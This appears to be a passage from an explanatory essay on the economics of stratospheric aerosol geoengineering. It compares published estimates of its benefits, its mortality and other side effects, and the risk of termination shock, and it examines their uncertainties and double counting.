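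Bickel and Lane were unsure whether planes could keep releasing a corrosive gas and produce droplets of the right size, so they based their cost estimate on naval guns. Firing about two shells a minute continuously would cost $22.8 billion a year, or $230 billion in present value. The benefit was still 27 times the cost. But they probably assumed too little sulfur, because Duffey's simulations imply that a degree of cooling takes about five times as much. With that much sulfur, the guns would cost over $1 trillion in present value, almost a fifth of the benefit. Aircraft would be much cheaper if they could do the job. Bickel and Lane quote another estimate that lifting the same material by fighter jet would cost about a tenth as much as firing it from guns.

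Liu, Moore and colleagues (2023) treated the climate more carefully in *Solar geoengineering and carbon removal significantly lower economic climate damages*. They fed regional temperatures from 48 climate models into PAGE-ICE, a later version of the model that produced the $551 trillion total. They compared 12 scenarios and ran PAGE-ICE 100,000 times to capture the uncertainty. Only six of the 48 climate models had simulated the main geoengineering scenarios.

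Liu and colleagues estimated that under very high emissions, warming would reach 4.9°C and climate damage would cost 3.7% of world output in 2100. Geoengineering that held warming to about 3°C would reduce the loss to 1.6%, with a 90% range of 0.7% to 3.3%. Letting emissions rise until 2040 and then removing enormous amounts of carbon dioxide would reduce it to 0.9%. They also tested a more moderate programme that supplemented existing climate pledges and held warming to 1.5°C. Damage was about as low as the 0.6% in their most ambitious scenario of emission cuts.

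Liu and colleagues' results also depend heavily on incomes. In a middle scenario without geoengineering, warming also reaches about 3°C, but the loss as a share of output is close to the 3.7% of the very high emissions scenario. They attribute this to incomes being half as high in the middle scenario. In a scenario of regional rivalry, the loss is 20%, even though emissions are lower than in the very high emissions scenario. On these numbers, doubling incomes reduces the percentage loss about as much as 2°C of cooling.

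A third estimate uses FUND, an integrated assessment model that adds up damage by sector, including farming, water, heating, air conditioning, storms, disease and sea-level rise. The conference abstract *Leveraging Integrated Assessment Models to Assess Socioeconomic Impacts of Potential Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (Ansah, 2025) applies FUND to two sets of simulations from the same climate model. In GLENS, geoengineering offsets the warming from very high emissions between 2020 and 2100, while in ARISE it offsets the warming from moderate emissions between 2035 and 2064.

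| Simulation | Loss without geoengineering | Result with geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| GLENS, very high emissions | up to 6% of GDP | net saving of up to 0.6% |
| ARISE, moderate emissions | up to 1% of GDP | net saving of up to 1% |

Ansah estimates that the running cost would peak at about 0.03% of GDP, even for GLENS. The 6% loss is based on an emissions scenario that its designers have since dropped as implausible, so the ARISE figures better represent a likely future.

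A net saving is surprising because it means cooling would leave the world better off than if warming had done no damage at all. One plausible explanation is that in FUND, extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow, and a cooled world keeps that benefit while avoiding much of the heat. If so, the saving depends on crops responding to carbon dioxide as well in dimmer light as they do in full sun.

### From cooler temperatures to avoided damages

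In DICE, damage depends only on the global average temperature. PAGE-ICE uses regional temperatures, so Liu and colleagues' results reflect uneven cooling, but its damage function leaves out rainfall, and better climate simulations can't correct that. Economists who use these models to study geoengineering assume that a world cooled from 3°C of warming to 2°C would have the same damage as one that had only warmed by 2°C.

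A damage function uses temperature as a stand-in for everything that changes along with it. When greenhouse gases warm the planet, rainfall shifts, seas rise and oceans acidify over the same decades. Cooling the planet with particles would weaken these links, some more than others. Deaths from heatwaves and lost working hours should follow temperature closely, so the usual estimates should still be fairly accurate. Sea level depends on heat that oceans and ice sheets have absorbed over a long time, so it would lag behind the cooling. For crops, the function could err in either direction. Yields could be higher than it predicts because of less heat and more carbon dioxide, or lower because of less sunlight or rain.

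Damage functions based on past weather also have a weakness in that most of the variation behind them is natural. Bilal and Känzig estimate their very large losses from years when the whole planet was unexpectedly warm, and about half of the loss comes from storms, droughts and other extremes. Particles that cooled the oceans would presumably prevent many of these extremes, but hot years with normal sunlight can't show how rainfall behaves when sunlight is dimmer. The other half of the loss has no identified cause, so whether cooling would prevent it is hard to say. A very high D0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that geoengineering would have an equally high benefit.

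In the worked example, geoengineering builds up steadily from nothing in 2026 to 1°C of cooling in 2100, so that warming reaches 2°C instead of 3°C. No programme could start that soon, but the proportions are still useful. Discounted at 3%, damage up to 2100 falls from $108 trillion to $65 trillion, a saving of $43 trillion. If only three-quarters of the damage depends on temperature when the cooling comes from particles, the saving is $32 trillion, and if only half does, it is about $22 trillion.

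### Why the running cost hardly affects the result

The next table compares that programme's running cost with its benefit. The last column uses Tol's quadratic damage curve, one of the lowest, which reduces the saving to about $18 trillion.

| Yearly cost per degree | Present value up to 2100 | Share of a $43 trillion benefit | Share of an $18 trillion benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | $0.18 trillion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
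| $43 billion | $0.43 trillion | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| $63 billion | $0.63 trillion | 1.5% | 3.4% |

Even if the running cost is three times the engineers' estimate and the damage is near the bottom of the published range, the running cost is only a few percent of the benefit. A better aircraft can therefore make a programme easier to start, but hardly affects whether it is worthwhile. An error of ten percentage points in the share of damage that follows temperature would change the estimated benefit by $4.3 trillion, about 24 times the running cost at Smith's rate.

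The harm from side effects and failure can easily be as large. A side effect that reduced world output by 0.1% each year would cost $5.8 trillion in present value on the same terms. Hartzmark and Shue's model includes the risk that a programme stops suddenly, along with the weaker incentive to cut emissions and develop carbon removal while it runs. Even with such low running costs, they find only a modest net benefit from having the technology. The size of that benefit depends on how long a programme lasts and how soon clean energy or carbon removal makes it unnecessary.

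## Side effects counted in money and in lives

The side-effect cost, S in the break-even formula, covers harms as different as skin cancer and a weaker monsoon. Researchers have estimated deaths from side effects in some detail, but for many of the other harms they have simulated the physical change without putting a price on it.

| Side effect | How it arises | What researchers have estimated |
|---|---|---|
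| Ozone loss | Droplets speed up reactions in which chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground | Deaths from skin cancer, but not cataracts |
| Falling particles | Sulfate sinks to the ground, where people breathe it in | Deaths |
| Other air pollution | Cooler, drier air changes how particles and smog form and how fast rain removes them | Deaths |
| Shifted rainfall | Evaporation falls, and uneven cooling moves the tropical rains | Rainfall, but rarely the loss in money |
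| Dimmer, more diffuse light | Particles scatter sunlight back to space and sideways | Costs for electricity systems, and yields for crops |
| Damage to ecosystems | Light, rainfall and acid deposition all change | No reliable price |
| Conflict and lack of consent | A few countries could control a climate that everyone shares | No reliable price |

### Deaths from pollution and ultraviolet light

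Eastham, Weisenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of sulfate geoengineering on mortality from air quality*, modelled a programme that cools the planet by 1°C in 2040. They added sulfate to a model of the atmosphere's chemistry, then changed temperature and rainfall separately to estimate how many deaths each change would cause.

| Cause | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
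| Injected particles reaching the ground | +7,400 |
| Chemical effects, including ozone loss | −20,000 |
| Cooler air | +26,000 |
| Less rain | +13,000 |
| Total | +26,000 (95% interval −30,000 to +79,000) |

The sulfate falling from the stratosphere kills relatively few people because it comes down all over the planet. A tonne released at ground level exposes people to 25 times as much fine-particle pollution as a tonne released in the stratosphere.

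The chemical effects save lives on balance, even though they include damage to the ozone layer. The extra ultraviolet light causes about 4,100 deaths a year from skin cancer. But ozone near the ground is a pollutant, and its concentration falls because less of it sinks from the stratosphere and ultraviolet light breaks down more of it. This prevents about 23,000 deaths.

Most of the added deaths come from the cooling itself. In cooler air, more of the nitric acid from existing emissions turns into fine particles, which cause 69,000 deaths, but smog forms more slowly, which prevents 43,000. Less rain also leaves particles in the air longer.

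A newer estimate of the total is close to zero. Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small*, used a climate model in which the particles, the chemistry and the weather affect one another. Eastham and colleagues had fixed the weather in advance, so their model couldn't show how the particles would change winds. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a programme that holds warming at about 1.5°C causes about 14,000 more deaths a year from fine particles in the 2060s and prevents about 14,000 from ozone. Over the preceding three decades, cleaner air prevents about 250,000 deaths a year with or without geoengineering.

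But Wang and colleagues' model leaves out nitrate particles, which account for the largest number of added deaths in the older study, so the newer result can't rule out the older one. In another simulation, described in *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (2026), geoengineering reduced fine-particle pollution by 8.7%, mainly because the air held less dust and sea salt. Reflective's *Surface Air Quality*, part of a database of uncertainties about aerosol injection, gives a 10–50% chance that cooling by 0.5°C would raise deaths from air pollution by more than 2%. On present evidence, the net change in deaths is probably small compared with the toll of ordinary air pollution, but researchers don't know whether it would be an increase or a decrease.

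The two main studies also differ on whether the harm depends on the amount of sulfur. Eastham and colleagues assumed that deaths from falling particles rise in proportion to it. In Duffey's simulations, low-flying aircraft need nearly three times as much sulfur for the same cooling, so under that assumption, using them would raise the 7,400 deaths to about 20,000. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of sulfur and deaths from fine particles.

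### Rainfall and light

Pricing lost rainfall requires a rainfall forecast, and climate models disagree. *Uncertainty in Regional Monsoon Responses to Solar Radiation Modification* (Hirasawa, 2026) compared three ways of keeping warming near 1.5°C (injecting aerosols at middle latitudes, injecting them seasonally at high latitudes, and brightening ocean clouds). In most of the six monsoon regions studied, the results depended more on which of the four climate models was used than on which method was simulated. A cost estimate based on a single model's rainfall may therefore reflect that model's peculiarities.

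In South Asia, unlike elsewhere, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of model for most features of the monsoon, so the harm in one of the world's most populous regions depends heavily on a decision governments have yet to make. For example, cooling only one hemisphere endangers tropical rainfall by changing the flow of heat and moisture across the equator, according to *Antipyretic Medication for a Feverish Planet*.

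The effect on solar power is easier to price. In *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems*, Kebrich, Kamp and colleagues (2025) simulated injecting 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, enough to cool the planet by about 2°C. Average solar output fell by 0.25% in the tropics and by up to 4% in the far north, with losses of up to 12% in northern Europe in summer. They also designed the cheapest fully renewable energy system for each of 28 regions, with and without the dimming. With it, most systems included slightly more wind power, and total costs changed by between −0.25% and +0.5%.

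Even so, if the world spends $5 trillion a year on energy, 0.5% of that would be $25 billion, about 70% of the $36 billion that 2°C of cooling would cost at Smith's rate. Kebrich and colleagues also left out effects on wind and hydropower.

Crops may lose less than expected from the dimming alone, because diffuse light reaches lower leaves that would otherwise be in shade.

### Lives saved by cooling

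Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, made the first numerical comparison between deaths from sulfate injection and the deaths from heat and cold that cooling would prevent. They used a climate model that divides the atmosphere into cells about 50 km across. One simulation kept the climate of the 1990s. Another doubled carbon dioxide, which warmed the planet by 2.5°C. A third doubled carbon dioxide and dimmed the sun by 1.7%, which removed 2.2°C of the warming. They used the last 100 years of each run, to give the climate time to settle.

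Harding and colleagues estimated deaths from temperatures using a statistical model by Tamma Carleton and colleagues, who had compared death rates with daily temperatures within 40 countries. Heat and cold both kill, and the number of deaths depends on people's age, income and the climate they are used to. Harding and colleagues applied the model to 24,378 regions, each about the size of a US county. They used the population and incomes projected for 2080 under SSP3, a scenario of regional rivalry, and assumed that people had adapted to whichever climate they lived in.

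Each degree of cooling is estimated to prevent about 4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. In a population of 11.7 billion, that is more than 400,000 lives saved annually. The 90% interval runs from 1.2 million additional deaths to 2.7 million fewer.

The central estimate of 4 deaths avoided per 100,000 people assumes that incomes grow and people adapt to a warmer climate. If incomes grow but people stay adapted to the climate of the 1990s, the estimate rises to 10. If incomes don't grow either, it rises to 21. The central estimate also leaves out what people spend on adapting, such as on air conditioning, and cooling the planet would save some of that money.

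Dimming the sun prevented slightly more deaths per degree of cooling than lowering carbon dioxide did, though the difference was within the margin of error. Dimming cools the tropics more, and most people there benefit from lower temperatures. Deaths fell in Delhi but rose in Boston, where the additional deaths from cold outnumbered the deaths avoided from heat.

Harding and colleagues used Eastham's estimate of 26,000 deaths for the harms. That is about 0.3 deaths per 100,000 among the 9 billion people expected in 2040. Dividing 4 by 0.3 gives a benefit about 13 times as large as the harm. In an essay about the study, Keith and Harding round this to ten to one.

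The ratio varies considerably depending on which harms are counted. Eastham's figure includes pollution that forms because the air is cooler, and that pollution should shrink as countries clean up their emissions. Keith and Harding therefore suggest that counting only the particles that fall to the ground may be better.

| Harms counted | Deaths per year from 1°C of cooling in 2040 | Benefit relative to harm |
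|---|---|---|
| All effects on pollution and ultraviolet light | 26,000 | about 13 to 1 |
| Falling particles and skin cancer | 11,500 | about 30 to 1 |
| Falling particles only | 7,400 | about 40 to 1 |
| All direct effects of the particles, including less ground-level ozone | −13,000 | no net harm |

The benefit is less robust than it appears in the table. Harding and colleagues repeated the calculation with the GLENS simulations, in which a programme injects sulfur at four latitudes and controls how the cooling is spread between the tropics and the poles. In the 2050s, each degree of cooling prevented only 0.1 deaths per 100,000. With deaths from pollution and ultraviolet light included, geoengineering caused a net 2 deaths per 100,000 in the 2040s and prevented a net 8 by the end of the century. GLENS assumes very high emissions, so the late benefit occurs in a hotter world than current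 policies imply.

GLENS simulates the particles themselves, whereas the main simulation only dims the sun. Wang and colleagues criticise that shortcut because particles also absorb heat and alter the chemistry and winds of the stratosphere. Ferraro, Charlton-Perez and Highwood (2014), in *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering*, found that dimming the sun produced less regional inequality than a layer of sulfate, so the simpler method may make the effects of geoengineering look more even across regions than they would be.

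### Why the chance of a net benefit is only 61%

Harding and colleagues drew 1,000 values from the range of possible benefits and 1,000 from the range of possible harms, and compared them. Lives saved exceeded lives lost in 61% of cases. This share is lower than the 13 to 1 ratio might suggest because the ratio compares only the central estimates, and the uncertainty around the benefit is several times larger than the benefit itself.

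Nearly all the doubt about whether cooling would save lives comes from the effects of heat and cold rather than from the sulfate. When Harding and colleagues ignored pollution and ultraviolet light, the chance that cooling would save lives rose only to 65%. Warming adds deaths on hot days and prevents deaths on cold ones, and the world total is the difference between these two large and uncertain numbers. As Keith and Harding explain, their mortality model doesn't show with high confidence that warming raises the average death rate. The effect is much more certain for a single hot or cold region.

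Harding and colleagues cite studies in which deaths from heat and cold make up about half of all the climate damage economists have priced. If cooling would save few lives, then warming kills fewer people than those studies assume, and D0 is too high. An analyst who uses a large D0 built on heat deaths therefore can't treat the 39% chance of a net loss as mainly a problem with sulfate.

The 61% figure does not settle the decision, because minimising expected deaths also requires knowing how many people die in each case. The 90% interval runs from 11 additional deaths per 100,000 for each degree of cooling to 23 fewer, so the possible gains are larger than the possible losses, and the expected result favours cooling. But someone who wants to be confident of doing no net harm would decide against cooling, because the interval includes additional deaths.

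### From deaths to dollars

At an assumed $5 million per life, the 26,000 deaths in Eastham's estimate would cost $130 billion a year, and 400,000 lives saved would be worth $2 trillion. Converting lives to money preserves the ratio of benefit to harm only if every life is given the same value. Economists often base that value on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and that amount rises with income.

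Suppose cooling saves 500,000 people in poor countries and kills 100,000 in rich ones, so that 400,000 fewer people die. If an analyst values lives at $1 million in the poor countries and $10 million in the rich ones, the benefit is $500 billion and the loss is $1 trillion, so the programme fails the test. Equity weighting would shift the result back in the programme's favour. The answer therefore depends on an ethical choice that a single figure for S does not show.

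Bronsther and Xu (2025) argue in *The social costs of solar radiation management* that the full cost of geoengineering is much higher than its modest technical cost. They estimate that the side effects of aerosol injection would cause between $0 and $809 billion of harm a year. The top of that range is about 0.7% of world output today and 45 times Smith's running cost for 1°C of cooling. A yearly figure like this can only be compared with the benefits of the same amount of cooling, because both harm and benefit grow with the size of the programme.

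Besides physical harm, Bronsther and Xu count the costs of coordination and political blame. Countries that prefer different temperatures have to agree on one, and paying each other to compromise may not be enough. *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, by Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which players who wanted different amounts of geoengineering could make such payments. The payments had only a modest effect, although in theory they could prevent excessive geoengineering. Blame could also be expensive, because a government that had cooled the planet might face demands for compensation after every drought, even those that would have happened anyway. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) still lists who should pay for damage as an open question for lawmakers.

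An expected-cost calculation needs a single number for the physical harm. Getting that number from a range requires probabilities, and the ones in this table are invented.

| Assumed odds | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Every value from $0 to $809 billion is equally likely | $405 billion |
| Zero is the most likely value, and the odds fall steadily to nothing at $809 billion | $270 billion |
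| A 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of $809 billion | $81 billion |

All three rows fit the published range, but they differ by a factor of five. Supporters can rightly say that the harm could be zero, but the expected harm is zero only if there is no chance of anything worse. A critic who uses $809 billion treats the top of the range as certain. In the third row, the most likely harm is zero, but a small chance of a large loss makes the expected harm several times what the aircraft would cost for a degree of cooling.

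A floor at zero can also bias the average upwards, because some side effects may be beneficial. Eastham's interval includes 30,000 fewer deaths. If the estimates follow a bell curve, counting any reduction in deaths as zero raises the average from 26,000 deaths to about 29,000. The bias is small in that case, but it would grow if benefits were more likely.

### Counting the same harm twice

An analyst can easily count the same loss from geoengineering twice, because cooling the planet also removes the benefits of warming. In the invented example with 500,000 lives saved and 100,000 lost, suppose the extra deaths come from colder winters. A damage function that includes deaths from both heat and cold already gives the net saving of 400,000. If the analyst then adds the 100,000 winter deaths to S as a side effect, the result is 300,000, which is too low but looks like a cautious estimate.

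Eastham's total carries the same risk of double counting. It attributes 39,000 deaths to cooler air and less rain, while the particles themselves prevent 13,000. If the damage estimates already include warming's effect on air pollution, S should include only the direct effects. Most published damage functions probably leave this effect out, in which case the 39,000 deaths should be counted, but only once. Reflective points out that the same amount of cooling by any other means would cause most of these changes too, so they are a poor reason to prefer emission cuts to particles.

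Emission cuts also prevent deaths from pollution, because less fuel is burned. Eastham and colleagues quote an estimate that moderate cuts would prevent about 1.3 million deaths a year by 2050, which is 50 times the number they attribute to geoengineering. If a geoengineering programme delayed those cuts, the delay could easily cause more deaths than the sulfate.

Crop losses need the same care. Reflective used to define a serious loss as a fall of more than 20% in a region's main crop, compared with a warmer world without geoengineering. In *Content Improvement and Expansion (Batch #6)*, it lowered the threshold to 10% but excluded losses that are only a missed benefit of warming. The new definition isolates what the particles do, so it suits S as long as D1 includes the missed benefit.

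Changes in rainfall can also be counted twice. One version of the worked example cut the saving by a quarter to allow for imperfect cooling. If part of that cut already accounts for altered rainfall, adding a separate cost for weaker monsoons would count the same harm again. The cost of a sudden stop belongs in F, also to avoid double counting.

### Harms without a price

Leaving a harm out of S has the same effect on the sum as setting its cost to zero. Reflective reasonably excludes social and geopolitical risks from its database because experts would probably disagree substantially about their probabilities. But if a programme added a 1% chance each year of a conflict that cost $5 trillion, the expected cost would be $50 billion a year, more than most estimates of the price of cooling the planet by a degree. Nobody has good evidence for that 1%, or for the 0% assumed in the usual calculation.

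Warming might also cause conflicts that cooling would prevent, and most damage estimates omit those too. An analyst who includes the risk of war in S should also consider it in D0. *Climate mitigation policies and the potential pathways to conflict* gives a reason to think geoengineering carries particular dangers. Most ways of tackling climate change are more likely in an already fairly peaceful world, whereas a government could begin solar geoengineering without much international cooperation.

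Ecosystems are hard to price even when the physical change is clear. Sulfate deposition could rise by a large percentage in remote regions with very clean air, although the world total would remain well below today's pollution. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues released detailed local climate projections in September 2026 (*Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*), partly so that researchers could study the effects on plants, animals and ecosystems. Until they do, a low estimate of ecological harm mostly reflects a lack of research.

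The monetary value of a side effect also depends on whether the people affected have the right to refuse it. A farmer who earns $1,000 a year could pay at most a few hundred dollars to stop a programme that threatened the monsoon, but might demand many thousands to accept the risk, or refuse at any price. The first amount applies if others may change the climate unless the farmer pays them not to, and the second applies if they need the farmer's permission. Cost-benefit analyses often use the first kind of amount because it is limited by income and easier to estimate, but the income limit gives poor people's objections less weight.

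Supporters can fairly answer that the same farmer never agreed to a century of greenhouse gas emissions either, and may want the cooling. Consent is therefore a problem for both choices, but this doesn't give us a price for either. Even Harding and colleagues, whose numbers favour cooling, say that a favourable ratio of benefits to risks isn't enough to justify using solar geoengineering.

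## The cost of stopping suddenly

The cost of failure, F in the break-even formula, is separate from the side effects of a working programme. It comes mainly from termination shock, the rapid return of masked warming. Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) found in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* that if the world made no effort to cut emissions, a yearly failure risk above about 0.5% could make geoengineering worse than letting the planet warm.

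### How the warming returns

Very little happens in the first weeks after the last flight. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, calculate that 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and half after about eight months. As the layer thins, more sunlight gets through and the land and sea surface begin to warm, but the deep ocean slows the warming. Even if all the particles vanished at once, only about a quarter of the eventual warming would arrive within a year, and about half within a decade.

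SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* describes a simulated programme that starts in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5°C. When the programme ends permanently some decades later, the temperature takes about ten years to climb most of the way to the level it would have reached without the programme. That is several times faster than greenhouse gases alone would have raised it. Land warms faster than the oceans, which temporarily disrupts rainfall. One study that SRM360 cites found that species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate.

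A programme can stop without causing a shock. Parker and Irvine argue that a shock requires a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and a delay of many months or longer before the cooling resumes. They take 0.2°C per decade as a tolerable rate of extra warming. Since about half of the response comes in the first decade, a programme that cooled the planet by 0.4°C could stop overnight without exceeding that rate. A larger one would have to be phased out over about 50 years for each degree of cooling. Geoengineering can therefore be stopped once it has started, contrary to a common claim, although 50 years is a long time for governments to keep to a plan.

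Short interruptions do limited harm. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, simulated a permanent stop, a ten-year phase-out, and interruptions of one and two years. According to SRM360, a one-year interruption to a large programme reduced its cooling by a fifth, but the cooling soon recovered. Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption* uses Farley and colleagues' method to estimate that if a programme stopped after ten years, having cooled the planet by 0.5°C, about 0.2°C of that cooling would be gone two years later.

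### A damage function that includes speed

An ordinary damage function gives the same loss for 3°C of warming whether it took a century or a decade to arrive. Estrada and colleagues added a second term for catastrophes caused by fast warming:

D = α₁T² + ω × α₂T⁴

D is the share of output lost and T is the warming. The first term is ordinary damage, which equals 0.4% of output times the square of the warming, or 2.5% of output at 2.5°C. This is the same curve as in the worked example. Estrada and colleagues derived it from Tol's review, though the 2.5% loss is higher than the 1.7% average that Tol reports at that temperature.

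The second term is the loss from a catastrophe, such as the collapse of a major ocean current, multiplied by its probability, ω. Estrada and colleagues set the loss at 25% of output at 3°C. Because it rises with the fourth power of the warming, it is only 5% at 2°C but 79% at 4°C. The probability depends on how fast the planet has warmed:

ω = 1/(1 + e^(−2(δ − 8)))

Here δ is the fastest yearly warming so far, divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year.

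| Fastest warming so far, per year | Multiple of the safe rate (δ) | Chance of catastrophe (ω) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03°C | 2 | less than 0.001% |
| 0.06°C | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.09°C | 6 | 1.8% |
| 0.12°C | 8 | 50% |
| 0.15°C | 10 | 98% |

The curve is very steep in the middle. Raising the warming rate by a third, from 0.09°C to 0.12°C a year, raises the chance of catastrophe from about 2% to 50%. Because δ records the fastest warming so far, the chance never falls during the century. Estrada and colleagues chose this design because changes such as the loss of an ice sheet are very hard to reverse. A few years of rapid warming therefore add to the expected loss in every later year, and the loss keeps growing as the planet warms.

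In the New Scientist article *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, Luhn reports that Gernot Wagner considers this treatment of speed innovative. Wagner takes the result to mean that solar geoengineering "is riskier than it looks at first glance".

### Damages if cooling works or fails

Estrada and colleagues' inaction case follows SSP5-8.5, a very high emissions scenario. Their geoengineering programme starts in 2020 and holds temperatures to those of SSP2-4.5, a moderate emissions scenario. If nobody cuts emissions, the programme is masking 2.13°C of warming by 2100. The table gives the present value of climate damages at a discount rate of 1.5%.

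| Future | Present value of damages | Compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cooling nor emission cuts | $868 trillion | – |
| Cooling works throughout | $393 trillion | 55% lower |
| Cooling stops in 2030, and the masked warming returns over 8 years | $1,001 trillion | 15% higher |
| Cooling stops in 2050, and the masked warming returns over 15 years | $3,698 trillion | more than 4 times as high |

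In the 2030 failure scenario, about 0.6°C of warming returns in eight years. The planet warms at about six times the safe rate, which puts the chance of catastrophe at about 2%. That is enough to make damages 30% higher in 2100 than if nobody had tried geoengineering.

By 2050 the programme is masking 1°C of warming, and the gap grows to 1.5°C by the time the masked warming has fully returned. The world warms at more than seven times the safe rate, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 40%, and damages in 2100 are 6.5 times those of inaction. If the world is 4.5°C warmer by then, ordinary damage is 8.1% of output, and 6.5 times that is more than half of world output. Estrada and colleagues chose 15 years to represent an attempt at a managed ending, so by their estimates even a fairly slow ending can be disastrous when this much warming has been masked.

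### A small yearly risk over a long programme

A programme with a small risk of permanent failure each year can still be more likely than not to fail eventually. If the chance of failure is p each year, the chance of failure within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over a century, a yearly risk of 0.1% gives about a 10% chance of failure, 0.5% gives about 40%, and 1% gives about 63% (Estrada and colleagues give 64%).

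The cost also depends on when the failure comes. Estrada and colleagues therefore calculated the damages for a failure in every possible year, weighted each result by its probability, and added them up:

E = Σ (1 − p)^(t−1) × p × PV(t) + (1 − p)^n × PV(none)

E is the expected present value of damages with geoengineering. PV(t) is the present value if the programme first fails in year t, and PV(none) is the present value if it never fails. The sum runs from year 1 to year n. The factor (1 − p)^(t−1) is the chance that the programme survives all the earlier years. If p is 1%, the chance that the first failure comes in year 1 is 1%, but for year 50 it is 0.61%, because the programme has to survive 49 years first.

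Estrada and colleagues estimate that, without emission cuts, geoengineering lowers expected damages only if its yearly risk of failure is below about 0.5%. This limit rises if the masked warming returns more slowly, reaching 4.5% if the return takes 20 years. At a yearly risk of 4.5%, the programme has a 97% chance of ending within 80 years. So even a programme that will almost certainly end early can lower expected damages if the warming returns slowly enough.

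Expected damages are highest when the yearly risk of failure is roughly 0.5–4%, and they peak at about 3%. They are lower at a risk of 10% because failures then tend to happen earlier, when they are less expensive. The next table splits an 80-year programme at year 30. This assumes, for simplicity, that the expensive failures are those after that point.

| Yearly failure risk | Fails in years 1–30 | Fails in years 31–80 | Never fails |
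|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 19% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 4% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 10% | 96% | 4% | less than 0.1% |

A programme of middling reliability is the most likely to last until stopping it would be dangerous, and then fail. A very unreliable programme usually collapses before it has masked much warming, and a very reliable one usually survives. Estrada and colleagues found the same pattern at every discount rate they tried, although higher rates widened the range in which geoengineering was worthwhile.

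Early emission cuts help because they leave less warming for the programme to offset. In the next table, countries start cutting emissions at different dates, and the programme offsets the remaining warming.

| Emission cuts begin | Warming hidden in 2100 | When geoengineering lowers expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.39°C | In most cases, unless the masked warming returns in under 5 years |
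| 2040 | 1.05°C | Mostly when the return takes at least 8–10 years |
| 2050 | 1.6°C | Mostly when the return takes more than 13 years |
| Never | 2.13°C | At yearly risks up to 0.5%, or up to 4.5% if the return takes 20 years |

Estrada and colleagues also tested fixed amounts of cooling with yearly failure risks from 0% to 10% and return times from 1 to 20 years. When emission cuts began in 2030, 0.3°C of cooling raised expected damages in 9.7% of these combinations, and 2°C did so in 59.4%. Without emission cuts, the shares were 25.7% and 95.9%. Because these are shares of the combinations tested, they are not probabilities and would change with a different range of risks.

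Estrada and colleagues conclude that geoengineering lowers expected damages only if emissions are cut rapidly, the risk of failure is very low and the phase-out is slow, but their own results are less restrictive. With emission cuts from 2030, most combinations are favourable even at high failure risks, provided the warming doesn't return too fast. Without cuts, fairly high failure risks are still tolerable if the phase-out takes 20 years.

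### Testing the assumptions

Estrada and colleagues chose SSP5-8.5 so that the world could reach tipping points with or without geoengineering, and they say the path's likelihood played no part in the choice. Scenario builders now call emissions that high implausible. A more realistic programme might hold warming at 1.5°C while current policies led to 2.8°C. It would be masking 1.3°C of warming in 2100, which is between the amounts in the 2040 and 2050 rows, so stopping suddenly could still cause a shock. But the world would end up cooler than under SSP5-8.5, and the catastrophe term is very sensitive to temperature. A catastrophe that is certain to occur costs 19% of output at 2.8°C and 127% at 4.5°C. The second figure is impossible and arises because the published formula has no upper limit.

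The catastrophe term also favors inaction. Under the standard settings, unabated warming proceeds at about four times the safe rate, so its chance of catastrophe is about 0.03%, even with more than 4°C of warming ahead. Many researchers think that ice sheets and ocean currents respond to the amount of warming as well as its speed. Estrada and colleagues tested lower thresholds, down to a 50% chance of catastrophe at only four times the safe rate. Inaction then became dangerous too, and geoengineering compared better with it as long as the masked warming took 15 years to return. When it took five years, geoengineering did worse under most settings. The finding that a fast rebound is dangerous is therefore much more robust than the dollar figures.

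Estrada and colleagues acknowledge that the 25% loss is speculative. Earlier estimates of the damage from tipping points ranged from 2.5% to 20% of output. Estrada and colleagues chose a higher figure partly because recent studies had found such large losses from ordinary warming. Kotz and colleagues retracted one of those studies six weeks before Estrada's paper came out, but others had also found large losses. Losses from 10% to 50% still gave mostly bad results for a five-year return. Estrada and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative, which is a good reason not to quote $3,698 trillion as a forecast.

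The Mount Pinatubo eruption provided one small natural test of a rebound. It cooled the planet by about 0.4°C, and *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* likens the rapid return of Arctic warming afterwards to a termination shock. If the 0.4°C came back over about three years, the planet warmed at nearly nine times the safe rate. The formula would put the chance of catastrophe above 80%, but none occurred. This is weak evidence because the world was only returning to the temperatures of a few years earlier. Ending a long programme would expose forests, farms and ice sheets to temperatures they had never experienced.

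The time the masked warming takes to return is also uncertain. Estrada and colleagues cite studies in which it returns within five to eight years of an uncontrolled stop, whereas the Royal Society estimates one to two decades. That difference could decide whether geoengineering is worthwhile in the 2040 row. But the catastrophe term depends on the year of fastest warming, which comes soon after the stop, so slower warming later would not make a sudden stop safe.

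The model also counts only permanent failures. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of an interruption each year, and that governments fail to restart it in time after one interruption in twenty. Over 80 years, at least one interruption is almost certain, but the risk of permanent failure is only 0.25% a year, or about 18% over the whole period. Using the 5% as the failure risk would greatly overestimate the danger.

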